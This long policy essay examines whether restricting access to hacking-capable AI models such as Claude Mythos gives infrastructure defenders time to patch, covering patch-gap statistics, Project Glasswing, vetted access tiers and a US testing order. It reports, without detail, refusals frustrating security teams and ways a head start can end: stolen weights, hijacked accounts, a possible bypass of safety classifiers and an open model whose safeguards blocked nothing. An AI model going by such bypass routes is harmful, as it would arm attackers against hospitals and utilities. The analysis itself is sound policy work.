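The best-known measure of the patch gap is in the telecoms company Verizon's yearly study of data breaches. It tracks flaws that CISA lists as already used by attackers, the ones most worth fixing. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the median time to fully patch such a flaw rose in a year from 32 days to 43. The roughly 13,000 organisations in the study had fully repaired only 26% of these flaws, down from 38%. The breaches in the study happened between November 2024 and October 2025, so the new frontier models can't explain the decline. Verizon blames the growing number of flaws, and Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026) quotes it as saying there are "too many vulnerabilities and not enough time for patching all of them".

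The security company Qualys supplied more than a billion repair records for Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR). *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) explains that Qualys counted every machine with a listed flaw and checked each week how many were still unrepaired. After 28 days, 35% were unrepaired, up from 27% a year earlier, and about 9% seemed likely to stay that way indefinitely. Yet the median time from detection to repair was unchanged at 9 days.

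The medians of 9 and 43 days probably measure different things. If a hospital patches 90 of its 100 computers in the first week and the other ten in the seventh, its median time to patch a computer is under a week. But removing the flaw from every computer takes seven weeks, and an intruder needs only one unpatched computer to get in.

Security teams closed more flaws than in any earlier year, but the number of cases still grew by 78%, from 296 million to 527 million. Abbasi concludes that only automatic repair, which Qualys sells, can keep up. That conclusion doesn't apply well to a controller that must not restart on its own. The records probably also make industrial equipment look more secure than it is, because plant operators often avoid scanning old controllers, since a scan can crash them.

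Figures for how soon attackers use a flaw depend on how the time is measured. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, measures the average time from the release of a patch to the first known attack. This fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates minus 7 days for 2025, which means that the first known attack came, on average, a week before the patch. The security company VulnCheck measures the median time from a flaw's appearance in the public catalogue to its use by attackers. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that this fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

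Both figures can be right, because a few flaws that attackers used long before anyone else knew of them lower the average but barely affect the median. Suppose attackers first use one flaw 365 days before its patch and four others 20, 80, 100 and 130 days after theirs. The average time from patch to first use is minus 7 days, and the median is 80 days.

VulnCheck found that attackers had used 23% of the exploited flaws on or before the day of publication, and fast patching can't prevent those first attacks. But at least half of the flaws had no known attack for 80 days or more, so an operator who patches within Verizon's figure of 43 days would fix most of them before attackers used them, while an operator who waits for a yearly shutdown would not.

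### The patch wave

In spring 2026 Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates across every kind of software at once. According to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*, his reasoning is that companies have built up decades of "technical debt", meaning old or careless code that they never fixed, and AI now lets skilled people find its flaws much faster.

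A moderate rise in patches can overwhelm a team that was just keeping up. Suppose a hospital's staff can sort, test and install 40 patches a month, and 38 arrive. VulnCheck counted 45% more published flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the six months before. If the hospital's patches rise by the same share, 55 arrive each month, and after a year the backlog is 180 patches, or four and a half months' work. A new patch then waits that long unless someone recognises that it is urgent.

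Deciding which flaws to fix first is the most valuable part of a security team's job. VulnCheck found only 1.4 newly exploited flaws for every 100 newly published ones, so a team that always chose correctly could ignore most new flaws. But the clearest sign that a flaw is urgent is that attackers have already used it. Prioritizing by that sign protects everyone except the first victims, and it works less well if attackers can quickly write exploits for many flaws.

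The NCSC's advice on patching works for offices but is hard to follow at a water plant. Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’* reports that the advice is to patch internet-facing systems first and then work inwards, turn on automatic updates that don't interrupt service, and replace equipment too old to patch. Firefox updates itself, so its users hardly noticed when Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found. Water pumps can rarely be updated automatically, and replacing the controllers in a treatment plant is a building project that a small town has to vote money for.

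The surge in reports of software flaws overloaded the people who receive them before it reached operators. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* links the closure of two programmes that rewarded people for finding flaws to a flood of AI-generated reports that people could not check fast enough. One of the programmes belonged to cURL, a free data-transfer tool built into countless devices. The NCSC has since warned organisations against rushing to hunt for flaws with AI, because they would still need to patch their systems, keep an inventory of their equipment and have human experts, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*.

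So far, few of the flaws found with AI are known to have been used in attacks. Garrity counted 1,061 published flaws that people had found with AI, of which attackers had used 14, or 1.3%, about the same share as for other flaws. Anthropic had announced 23,019 findings, but only 126 had reached the public catalogue. Garrity considers the danger real but overhyped. His data end in June 2026, before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC has reported since September, and nobody can count exploitation that victims haven't noticed. So few of Anthropic's findings may have been published because many are unimportant, or because most are still waiting for somebody to check and repair them, in which case most of the patches are still to come.

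### Who pays when an operator fails

Utilities and hospitals, like banks, have an incentive to spend too little on security, because much of the damage from an attack falls on other people. Suppose a town's water utility could spend $50,000 a year on monitoring that cuts the yearly chance of a week-long outage from 2% to 1%. The outage would cost the utility $1 million and everyone else in the town $20 million. On average, the monitoring would save the utility $10,000 a year, which is $40,000 less than it costs, but it would save the town as a whole $210,000. Economists call the $20 million an external cost, or externality. Because of it, even a well-run utility will buy less security than the town needs unless the government requires more or helps pay for it.

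The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare illustrates how such costs spread. Change, a subsidiary of the US health insurer UnitedHealth, handled about 15 billion transactions a year between insurers and the hospitals, doctors and pharmacies they pay. In February, criminals used a stolen password to log in through a remote-access page that did not require a second proof of identity. Nine days later they encrypted the company's systems. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom, but some services were down for weeks, and the criminals had taken data on about 190 million people.

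Hospitals kept treating patients but could not bill for them. Of nearly 1,000 hospitals that answered an American Hospital Association survey, 94% reported financial harm and 74% reported effects on patient care. In an American Medical Association survey, 55% of respondents said they had used personal money to keep their practices going. These figures may overstate the harm, because both associations were lobbying for relief and the worst-hit members had the most reason to answer. UnitedHealth lent providers about $9 billion without interest, and Medicare, the public insurer, advanced more than $3 billion. Providers had to repay both, so the money eased the shortage of cash but did not compensate them for extra work or lost business. UnitedHealth put its own costs for the year at $3.1 billion, but nobody has published a reliable total for everyone else.

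The attack on Change Healthcare is good evidence that security failures impose costs on outsiders, but weaker evidence that these externalities cause bad security. Change's owner, UnitedHealth, had a strong incentive to avoid a $3.1 billion loss, and a second login check is cheap. UnitedHealth's chief executive told Congress that the company was still modernising the older systems it had acquired with Change in 2022. This looks more like neglect than a calculation that others would bear the cost. The criminals also didn't exploit a software flaw, so restricting access to AI models would not have stopped them.

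### Could liability, insurance or purchasing rules do the job?

Opponents of government control over AI models can accept that operators underinvest in security and still argue that the remedy should target operators and their suppliers rather than AI models. Courts could make a negligent operator pay for the harm it causes, insurers could charge careless clients more, and governments and hospitals could refuse to buy equipment that its maker won't maintain.

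Liability would make operators bear more of the losses that outages cause the public. US courts often reject claims for purely financial losses from people who had no contract with the operator, and software licences usually exclude most claims against the maker. Legislators can change such rules. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of digital products to fix flaws throughout a support period, normally at least five years. That helps with new products, but a plant may run a controller for twenty years, and the law can't compel a maker that has gone out of business to fix it. Lawsuits also work poorly against a town-owned utility, because the residents who suffered the outage pay the damages through their water bills.

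Insurers already require many clients to have backups and a second login check, and a stricter insurer might have helped Change Healthcare. But a policy mainly covers the client's own losses, so its price doesn't reflect most of the harm to others. Since 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Operators may therefore have no cover for the attacks governments fear most, and insurers may have less reason to insist on precautions against them.

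Purchasing and product rules have gone furthest for medical devices. Since 2023, makers of new devices that can connect to the internet have had to give the FDA a plan for patching them and a list of the software inside, but hospitals still use devices they already owned. US regulators impose security standards directly on operators of the high-voltage power grid, who must check for new patches every 35 days and, within another 35 days, either install them or adopt a plan to reduce the risk. The Environmental Protection Agency took a milder approach to water systems in 2023, asking states to review cybersecurity during inspections, but withdrew the request after several states and water associations sued.

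These remedies have gaps, but they address the externality at its source. A utility's underinvestment is a reason to regulate or subsidise the utility, but not a separate reason to control who uses an AI model. AI developers may impose external costs of their own if their products help attackers, though liability could in principle cover those too. This argument is weaker on timing, because rules for new equipment can take a decade or two to reach most plants and hospitals, while open-weight models trail the frontier on hacking tasks by months. Any case for restricting models to protect infrastructure depends on that difference in speed, and on whether a restriction delays attackers long enough for operators to improve their defences.

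### What US operators have received

President Donald Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up voluntary testing of models before release and gave several agencies 30 days to help infrastructure operators. CISA had to make it easier for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The Treasury had to form a clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and industry volunteers to coordinate searches for flaws, confirm the findings and decide which patches should go out first.

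The clearinghouse could do some of the sorting for small operators, which is the task they are least able to do themselves. Access to a model helps them less. A rural hospital that finds a flaw in a scanner still needs the manufacturer to fix it, so the same search would do more good if the manufacturer ran it. The hospital could still use a model to find exposed devices and default passwords, if it has someone to act on the results. Project Glasswing has also given some utilities access, but they face the same limit. The order provides no new money for repairs. It directs the White House budget office to look for existing grants that could go to developers of AI tools for detecting flaws, which would increase the number of patches.

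On 10 June CISA (2026) issued a directive requiring federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and letting them postpone the rest. *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026) reports that agencies have three days to fix the worst flaws, which are those in exposed systems that attackers are already using, can exploit automatically, and can use to gain full control. The agencies had 180 days, until early December, to start meeting the deadlines. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, CISA cited AI's effect on the number of flaws and the time left to fix them. The directive binds only federal civilian agencies. CISA "strongly encourages" everyone else to do the same, but a utility that patches its controllers once a year can't meet a three-day deadline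 and could more realistically disconnect the affected device from the internet.

Two other programmes are aimed directly at operators. EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring* describes Gold Eagle, which began in July, as coordinating the search for flaws across critical infrastructure and widening companies' access to advanced models. This closely matches the clearinghouse in the order. CI Fortify, run by CISA, helps operators keep essential services going during a major disruption. This may be the more useful of the two for equipment that nobody can patch in time, as the manual pumps in Aliquippa suggest. In its new strategy, CISA also promises to help modernise industrial control systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense*.

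CISA has taken on this work with far fewer people. MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats* reports that senators heard at a 19 November hearing that the agency had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025. McKay reports that in late August CISA dropped six kinds of security assessment that its regional staff had offered operators for free. CISA called them redundant. A large power company can buy such an assessment elsewhere, but a waterworks with 12 employees may go without.

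The administration has since changed direction, at least on hiring. By the time the White House published *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026), six days after the hearing, CISA had added more than 200 people and expected to add more than 400 others in the coming months, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. Even if they all arrive and nobody leaves, CISA will probably still be several hundred people short of its earlier size. New staff also can't all start right away. About 250 recruits were waiting for security clearance in September, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. The administration's 2027 budget proposal, however, would cut CISA's funding by $385 million and eliminate about 867 positions.

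Michael LoSapio, Trump's nominee to lead CISA, told senators that more money doesn't necessarily bring more security. That is true, and most of the critics' evidence concerns staff and budgets rather than damage that a larger agency would have prevented. In August, House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, to study the cuts, and acknowledged in their letter that little was known about the effects (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*).

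Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, told the hearing that CISA had identified a threat to water systems in July and sent staff to brief the states, including hers. She said the proposed budget would cut the programmes that deliver such warnings. A utility whose only security specialist does the job in his spare time is unlikely to find such a threat on its own.

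## Does restricting access to a model give defenders enough time?

Developers who restrict their most capable models say that the delay gives defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes it as "a window of time" for finding and fixing flaws before attackers get similar models. The argument has four steps, each of which can fail:

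1. A developer gives a new model to defenders before attackers can use it. Attackers must not steal the model, take over a defender's account or get past the safeguards on a public version.
2. The defenders search widely used software. They have to find the same flaws that attackers would later find with a similar model.
3. Maintainers write patches and operators install them. Both have to keep pace with the searches, because a flaw that somebody has found but not repaired is still open to attack.
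4. Rivals build equally capable models, and somebody releases one without effective safeguards. By then, operators must have repaired most of the flaws that matter.

The argument for restricting access is only that attackers will find fewer usable flaws than if everyone had received the model on the same day. A restriction can therefore be better than none even if it gives defenders too little time to fix everything.

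### The developers' schemes

Project Glasswing began on 7 April 2026 with about 50 organisations. Eleven were launch partners, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised the participants up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits run out, participants pay $25 per million tokens they send to the model and $125 per million it generates.

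Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced about 150 new partner organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. The total rose to about 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. It wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools, so Glasswing reached a tiny share of them.

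In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into Specialized Access, the least restricted of its three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the conditions for all three. By default Anthropic keeps records of what users ask to look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw anyone's access. It may turn down organisations that could pass the capability on or be forced to share it, and it is more cautious with those that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or police.

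OpenAI started with a wider scheme and lighter checks. Its Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026, gave individuals fewer refusals on security work once they had verified their identity through an automated process. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* also promised $10 million in credits to teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. OpenAI later offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained for security work, to users willing to go through more checks.

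In August OpenAI divided access into two levels under the name Daybreak. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as finding flaws, analysing malware and checking patches, while Daybreak Red also covers offensive tasks. Blue members use general-purpose models with adjusted safeguards. The newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, has been available since November, but only to selected Red customers.

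### What Glasswing has found and repaired

Glasswing's partners mostly search their own code. Anthropic reported on 22 May that they had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. By October the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Mozilla has said that it fixed the 271 flaws in Firefox, but for most partners Anthropic has given only totals, saying that details of unpatched flaws would endanger users. Outsiders therefore can't tell what share of the flaws the partners have fixed.

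They can check more of Anthropic's own search of open-source software, because the company publishes a running count. Coopersmith copied the May figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
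| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers patched flaws faster than before, but new reports arrived even faster, so the number of flaws waiting for a patch tripled. Maintainers patched 532 flaws between the two dates, or about 100 a month. Roughly 3,000 flaws were waiting on average, so they patched about 3% of them each month.

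Human review is the first bottleneck. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates and confirmed 94% of them as real, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 flaws to maintainers after this review. It sent maintainers another 3,225 without outside review, in some cases because they had asked for that. The maintainers are the second bottleneck. Some told Anthropic in the spring to slow down because they needed more time to write patches, and Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* now commits the company to agreeing on a pace with a project's maintainers before sending them a large batch.

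The 3% figure probably understates what maintainers can do, because Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement, and many of the reports were recent. In May, Anthropic wrote that serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably covers only the bugs already patched, which at that point were 75 of the 530 serious ones.

#### An outside check

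Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, who counted the flaws found with AI in the first half of the year, also compared Anthropic's totals with its public ledger, which lists each flaw the company has reported or plans to report. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) finds 217 entries marked as fixed, compared with 629 on Anthropic's dashboard. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, used the lower number. Anthropic had updated the ledger in occasional batches, which may explain part of the gap. Even if the higher number is right, maintainers had patched only one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

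The ledger also suggests that the flaws may be less serious than Claude rated them. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers may play down flaws in their own work, but they also know which parts of the code an attacker can reach. If they are right, counts based on Claude's ratings overstate the number of urgent repairs by almost 80%. In April, by contrast, Mythos Preview's ratings closely matched those of Anthropic's outside experts on 198 reports.

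Some reports are wrong or useless. The maintainers of cURL, the data-transfer tool, judged that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning tool described no vulnerability. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched before Anthropic reported them, and by November the ledger listed 1,654 duplicates. This overlap gives the head-start argument some support, because it suggests that different searches find the same flaws, but it also means that a flaw waiting in Anthropic's queue may not be secret. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), the team behind OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely, has seen several bugs that AI tools found turn up again in another researcher's work, and will now release fixes more often.

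Early on, the security expert Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote *Taking Stock*, dismissed Project Glasswing as a "fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He also complained that Anthropic withheld the details, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right about the last point, restricting Mythos gives defenders almost no head start, since attackers could find the same flaws with models they already have. Anthropic's tests on open-source projects suggest that Mythos is better, at least at finding the most serious crashes, and that its lead in writing exploits is much larger, but the company ran those tests itself.

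### How far do the repairs get?

Suppose defenders know of 10,000 serious flaws on the first day and repair 20% of the remaining ones each month. After t months, 10,000 × 0.8^t are left, which is about 4,100 after four months and 2,100 after seven. The result depends heavily on the repair rate:

| Share of remaining flaws repaired each month | Left after four months | Left after seven months |
|---|---|---|
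| 20% | 4,100 | 2,100 |
| 10% | 6,600 | 4,800 |
| 3% (close to the open-source record) | 8,900 | 8,100 |

Even if a hospital repaired 20% of its remaining flaws each month, one that started with 20 of these flaws would still have about four after seven months, and an intruder may need only one. The head start helps more against attacks that chain several flaws. Suppose an attack needs three particular flaws, and defenders repair each one independently of the others. Each flaw has a 21% chance of still being open after seven months, so the chance that all three are open is 0.21^3, about 1%. At a repair rate of 3% a month, that chance is 53%. An attacker can look for other chains, but faster repair leaves fewer of them.

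The periods of four and seven months are estimates from the UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested two open-weight models in July 2026 and looked for the earlier closed model that each one matched. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. In the 32-step simulated network it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months on the short tasks and by more in the network. The open models were also cheaper to use. A long attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek.

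A lag of four to seven months from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April would have ended between early August and early November. But both open models had caught up only with systems released before Mythos, and AISI warned that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat April's large jump. A later test suggests the lag may be longer for difficult exploits. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at exploiting flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months.

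Defenders may have somewhat more time than AISI's figure suggests before anyone can download a model that matches Mythos Preview at its best. They have less time to prepare for attacks that need less skill. The attacks on South Korean banks relied mainly on an open model, and those that Britain's NCSC described in the autumn used old flaws that already had patches.

#### Patches that attackers can read

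The example counts a flaw as repaired only once every operator has installed the patch, whereas Anthropic's dashboard counts it once the maintainer has released one. Between release and installation, the patch can help attackers by showing them where the flaw is. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports a finding by Google's security teams that at least one attacker has an AI agent that turns new patches into working attacks without human help.

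Even professionals can take weeks to deliver a patch after a repair is published. Anthropic found a flaw in the Linux kernel that lets a stranger on the internet take complete control of some servers. The kernel's maintainers published a four-line repair in mid-October, but two widely used versions of Linux, Ubuntu and Red Hat, still had no patch ready on 31 October. An earlier edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the researcher Marcus Hutchins counted about 2.1 million servers that strangers could reach through the networking feature involved, and saw somebody scanning the internet, apparently for this flaw. Nobody had yet seen attackers exploit it on a large scale.

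Large companies that control their own updates do much better. Microsoft shipped more than 5,100 security fixes between January and mid-November 2026, or roughly 490 a month, compared with about 100 a month the year before. Customers who used Anthropic's public scanning product patched more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in its first three weeks. Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, now offers some customers patches written by AI before its engineers have finished testing them. These customers get fixes sooner but take on the risk that a patch breaks something. Utilities and hospitals patch slowly because their equipment is old and hard to stop, so more patches from suppliers mainly add to their backlog.

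#### New models find more flaws

The example also starts with a fixed stock of flaws, but a better model can find more. In October OpenAI ran an unreleased security model on the Linux kernel, one of the most closely examined programs in the world. The model reported 2,300 possible bugs and turned 948 of them into working exploits that give an ordinary user full control of a standard desktop machine. The search cost about $1.2 million, or less than $1,300 per exploit. During the search, other contributors patched more than 100 kernel flaws of the same kind and were publicly discussing about 300 more.

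Six months of searching with Mythos Preview had therefore left many of the kernel's flaws undiscovered. Each new model gives defenders more flaws to fix before open-weight rivals can find them, and it may arrive while defenders are still working through the previous list. They could catch up if findable flaws eventually become scarce, or if developers use models to keep flaws out of new code. Anthropic expects both. The figures so far can't confirm either, because the number of candidate flaws it has found is still rising quickly.

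### How the head start can end early

The lag of open-weight models gives defenders time only if attackers have to wait for those models. Someone who stole the weights of a restricted model could use it at once, without safeguards, and nobody could withdraw it. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic has built separate computing clusters for its most sensitive models to make theft harder.

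Taking over a vetted user's account would usually be easier than stealing the weights, and the risk grows with each organisation given access. Suppose that each organisation has a 1% chance per year of an intruder misusing its access, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such case in a year is then about 40% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. A stolen account does less damage than stolen weights because the developer can close it, but only after noticing the theft. To make account theft harder, Anthropic requires users of Defense Access, its lowest vetted tier, to adopt a phishing-resistant login method by 15 December 2026. By the same date they must stop using API keys, the passwords that programs use to connect to a model. Until then, the keys expire every seven days.

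Since August Anthropic has also offered Mythos 5 through tools that return only a finished result, such as a list of flaws with suggested patches. A user of such a tool can't ask the model for an exploit. This is a sensible way to reach more defenders, and it works best for code that only its owner has. Anyone can get the code of open-source software, and a detailed description of a flaw in it already gives an attacker a good start on an exploit. Preventing misuse there depends largely on how well Anthropic and its partners check who is scanning what.

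Attackers could also gain access to restricted capabilities by bypassing the safeguards on public models. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level capabilities. A week later it released Fable 5 with classifiers deliberately set to be cautious, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports. Within days the US government intervened because of a possible way to bypass those classifiers.

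Stricter filters also reduce the head start, because they slow down defenders outside the vetted schemes. By August many security teams were complaining of frequent refusals from several companies' models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Nor do one developer's filters restrict another's model. Within weeks of the April announcement, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on AISI's expert tasks, so the head start now lasts only as long as every company at that level keeps its safeguards working. Kimi K3, which anyone can download, helped AISI and its American partner with exploits and attacks, and its safeguards did not block anything.

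### What insiders gain

Several of Glasswing's launch partners, including CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, sell security products. They could learn to use Mythos Preview months before competitors without access. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Anthropic also decides which security companies may sell services based on its vetted models. Companies must apply separately for each service, and as of October Anthropic was not yet accepting applications for products that customers operate themselves.

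Developers also benefit from restricting access, because it attracts publicity, free credits bring in customers who may later pay, and partners that build products around a model will find it costly to switch. These benefits don't show that the restriction is insincere or ineffective. If Microsoft patches Windows, everyone who uses Windows is safer, whatever Microsoft's reasons for joining. The commercial motive matters more for the choice of members. A company choosing for profit would prefer rich customers and popular products, but under the head-start argument, access should go to those who maintain the code that most people depend on and have the least help. Glasswing's first members were mostly large companies, though the June expansion included non-profits that maintain widely used code.

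Anthropic's $35 million fund, announced in August, supports the weakest part of the process by giving credits to groups that patch open-source software or automate patching. But the credits pay only for using a model, and the people who have to review the patches are often volunteers. Groups could easily use a million dollars in credits to produce more reports than those volunteers can read.

### Anthropic's delay of its next model

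A developer can also give defenders time by delaying its next model. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic had raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to that work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, which shows how much a well-staffed company can repair when it controls both the code and the machines.

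Reports differ on what the delay covers. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has paused general releases of new advanced models as well as training, though it has kept releasing updates in recent months. Other accounts mention only the pause in training. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on later ones. Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* (2026) reports that the company may extend the delay past January if it is not satisfied with its progress.

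A six-week delay helps defenders only modestly. If they repair 20% of the remaining flaws each month, they would fix about 28% of them in that time, and if they repair 3% a month, they would fix less than 5%. Even that gain depends on no rival releasing a comparable model in the meantime, and Amodei himself says that a few months often separate the leading American companies. A delay by one company also doesn't slow open-weight developers, so it could shorten the next model's lead over them by the same six weeks.

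The delay may help more against theft, since it gives Anthropic time to improve its security before the new model's weights exist. Anthropic also gives something up by waiting, less than two weeks after its shares began trading, which makes the delay more credible than a promise about the future. But a company that waits while others continue can fall behind and face pressure not to wait again. Amodei has asked for a law that would let regulators block any developer's release or training run if they judged the risk unacceptable.

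## What does the US voluntary testing programme ask of developers?

Congress has not passed a law of the kind Amodei wants, but the federal government has a voluntary programme based on section 3 of President Trump's order of 2 June 2026. The government asks developers to let it test their most capable models before other outside users get them. The White House keeps most of the details private, but the order is public. Several press accounts misread the timing.

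### The path to the order

An earlier duty to report to the government lasted less than 15 months. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which required companies to tell the Commerce Department about any model they trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Some testing continued because Anthropic and OpenAI had each agreed in 2024 to share models with the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called CAISI.

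The announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 made the administration reconsider. By early May it was discussing a rule requiring the Pentagon to test any model used by federal, state or local government, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to another 70 organisations. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* attributes the opposition to national security and to doubts that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government.

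Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should do the testing. A draft order in May would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump rejected the draft hours before he was due to sign it, saying he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China. The version he signed in June allows up to 30 days and adds the Commerce Department to the list of those consulted. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) quotes David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, who called the shorter period "a game changer" because developers could comply without delaying their releases.

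### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how well a model can hack. They also had to decide how high a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model". The order contains no qualifying score or public definition. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but need not publish which models are covered.

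The NSA's director makes the final decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others in the Defense Department. The order is somewhat unclear about what that decision covers. Its phrase "such a determination" follows a reference to setting the threshold, but most readers take it to include the decision on each model. The Commerce Department helps design the benchmark, but the order doesn't name it among those the director must consult.

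#### Thirty days before what?

Under the text in the Federal Register, developers can give the government access to their models for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The government therefore gets access before the partners, and any public release comes after both. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026), Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) and Breaking Defense instead place the 30 days before public release. Breaking Defense also describes the government and the trusted partners as sharing the same 30 days.

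If a developer planned to give a model to its partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 May, the government's access under the order could begin on 30 January, 30 days before the partners received the model. If the 30 days were counted back from the public release instead, access would begin on 1 April, a month after the partners had started using the model. The difference is greatest for a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never planned to release to the public. If the programme had existed in the spring, the government could have asked for access to Mythos Preview from 8 March, 30 days before Project Glasswing began.

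Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offers three days still meets the order's terms. The order doesn't set how long partners should have the model before the public does, and it doesn't cover developers that have no partners and release straight to the public.

#### Confidentiality, partners and licensing

The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These protect the developer, which is handing over a valuable product before launch. The limits on use could also protect everyone else by stopping the NSA from taking a model it received for testing and using it to find flaws that it then keeps secret. The order leaves the terms to the separate voluntary framework.

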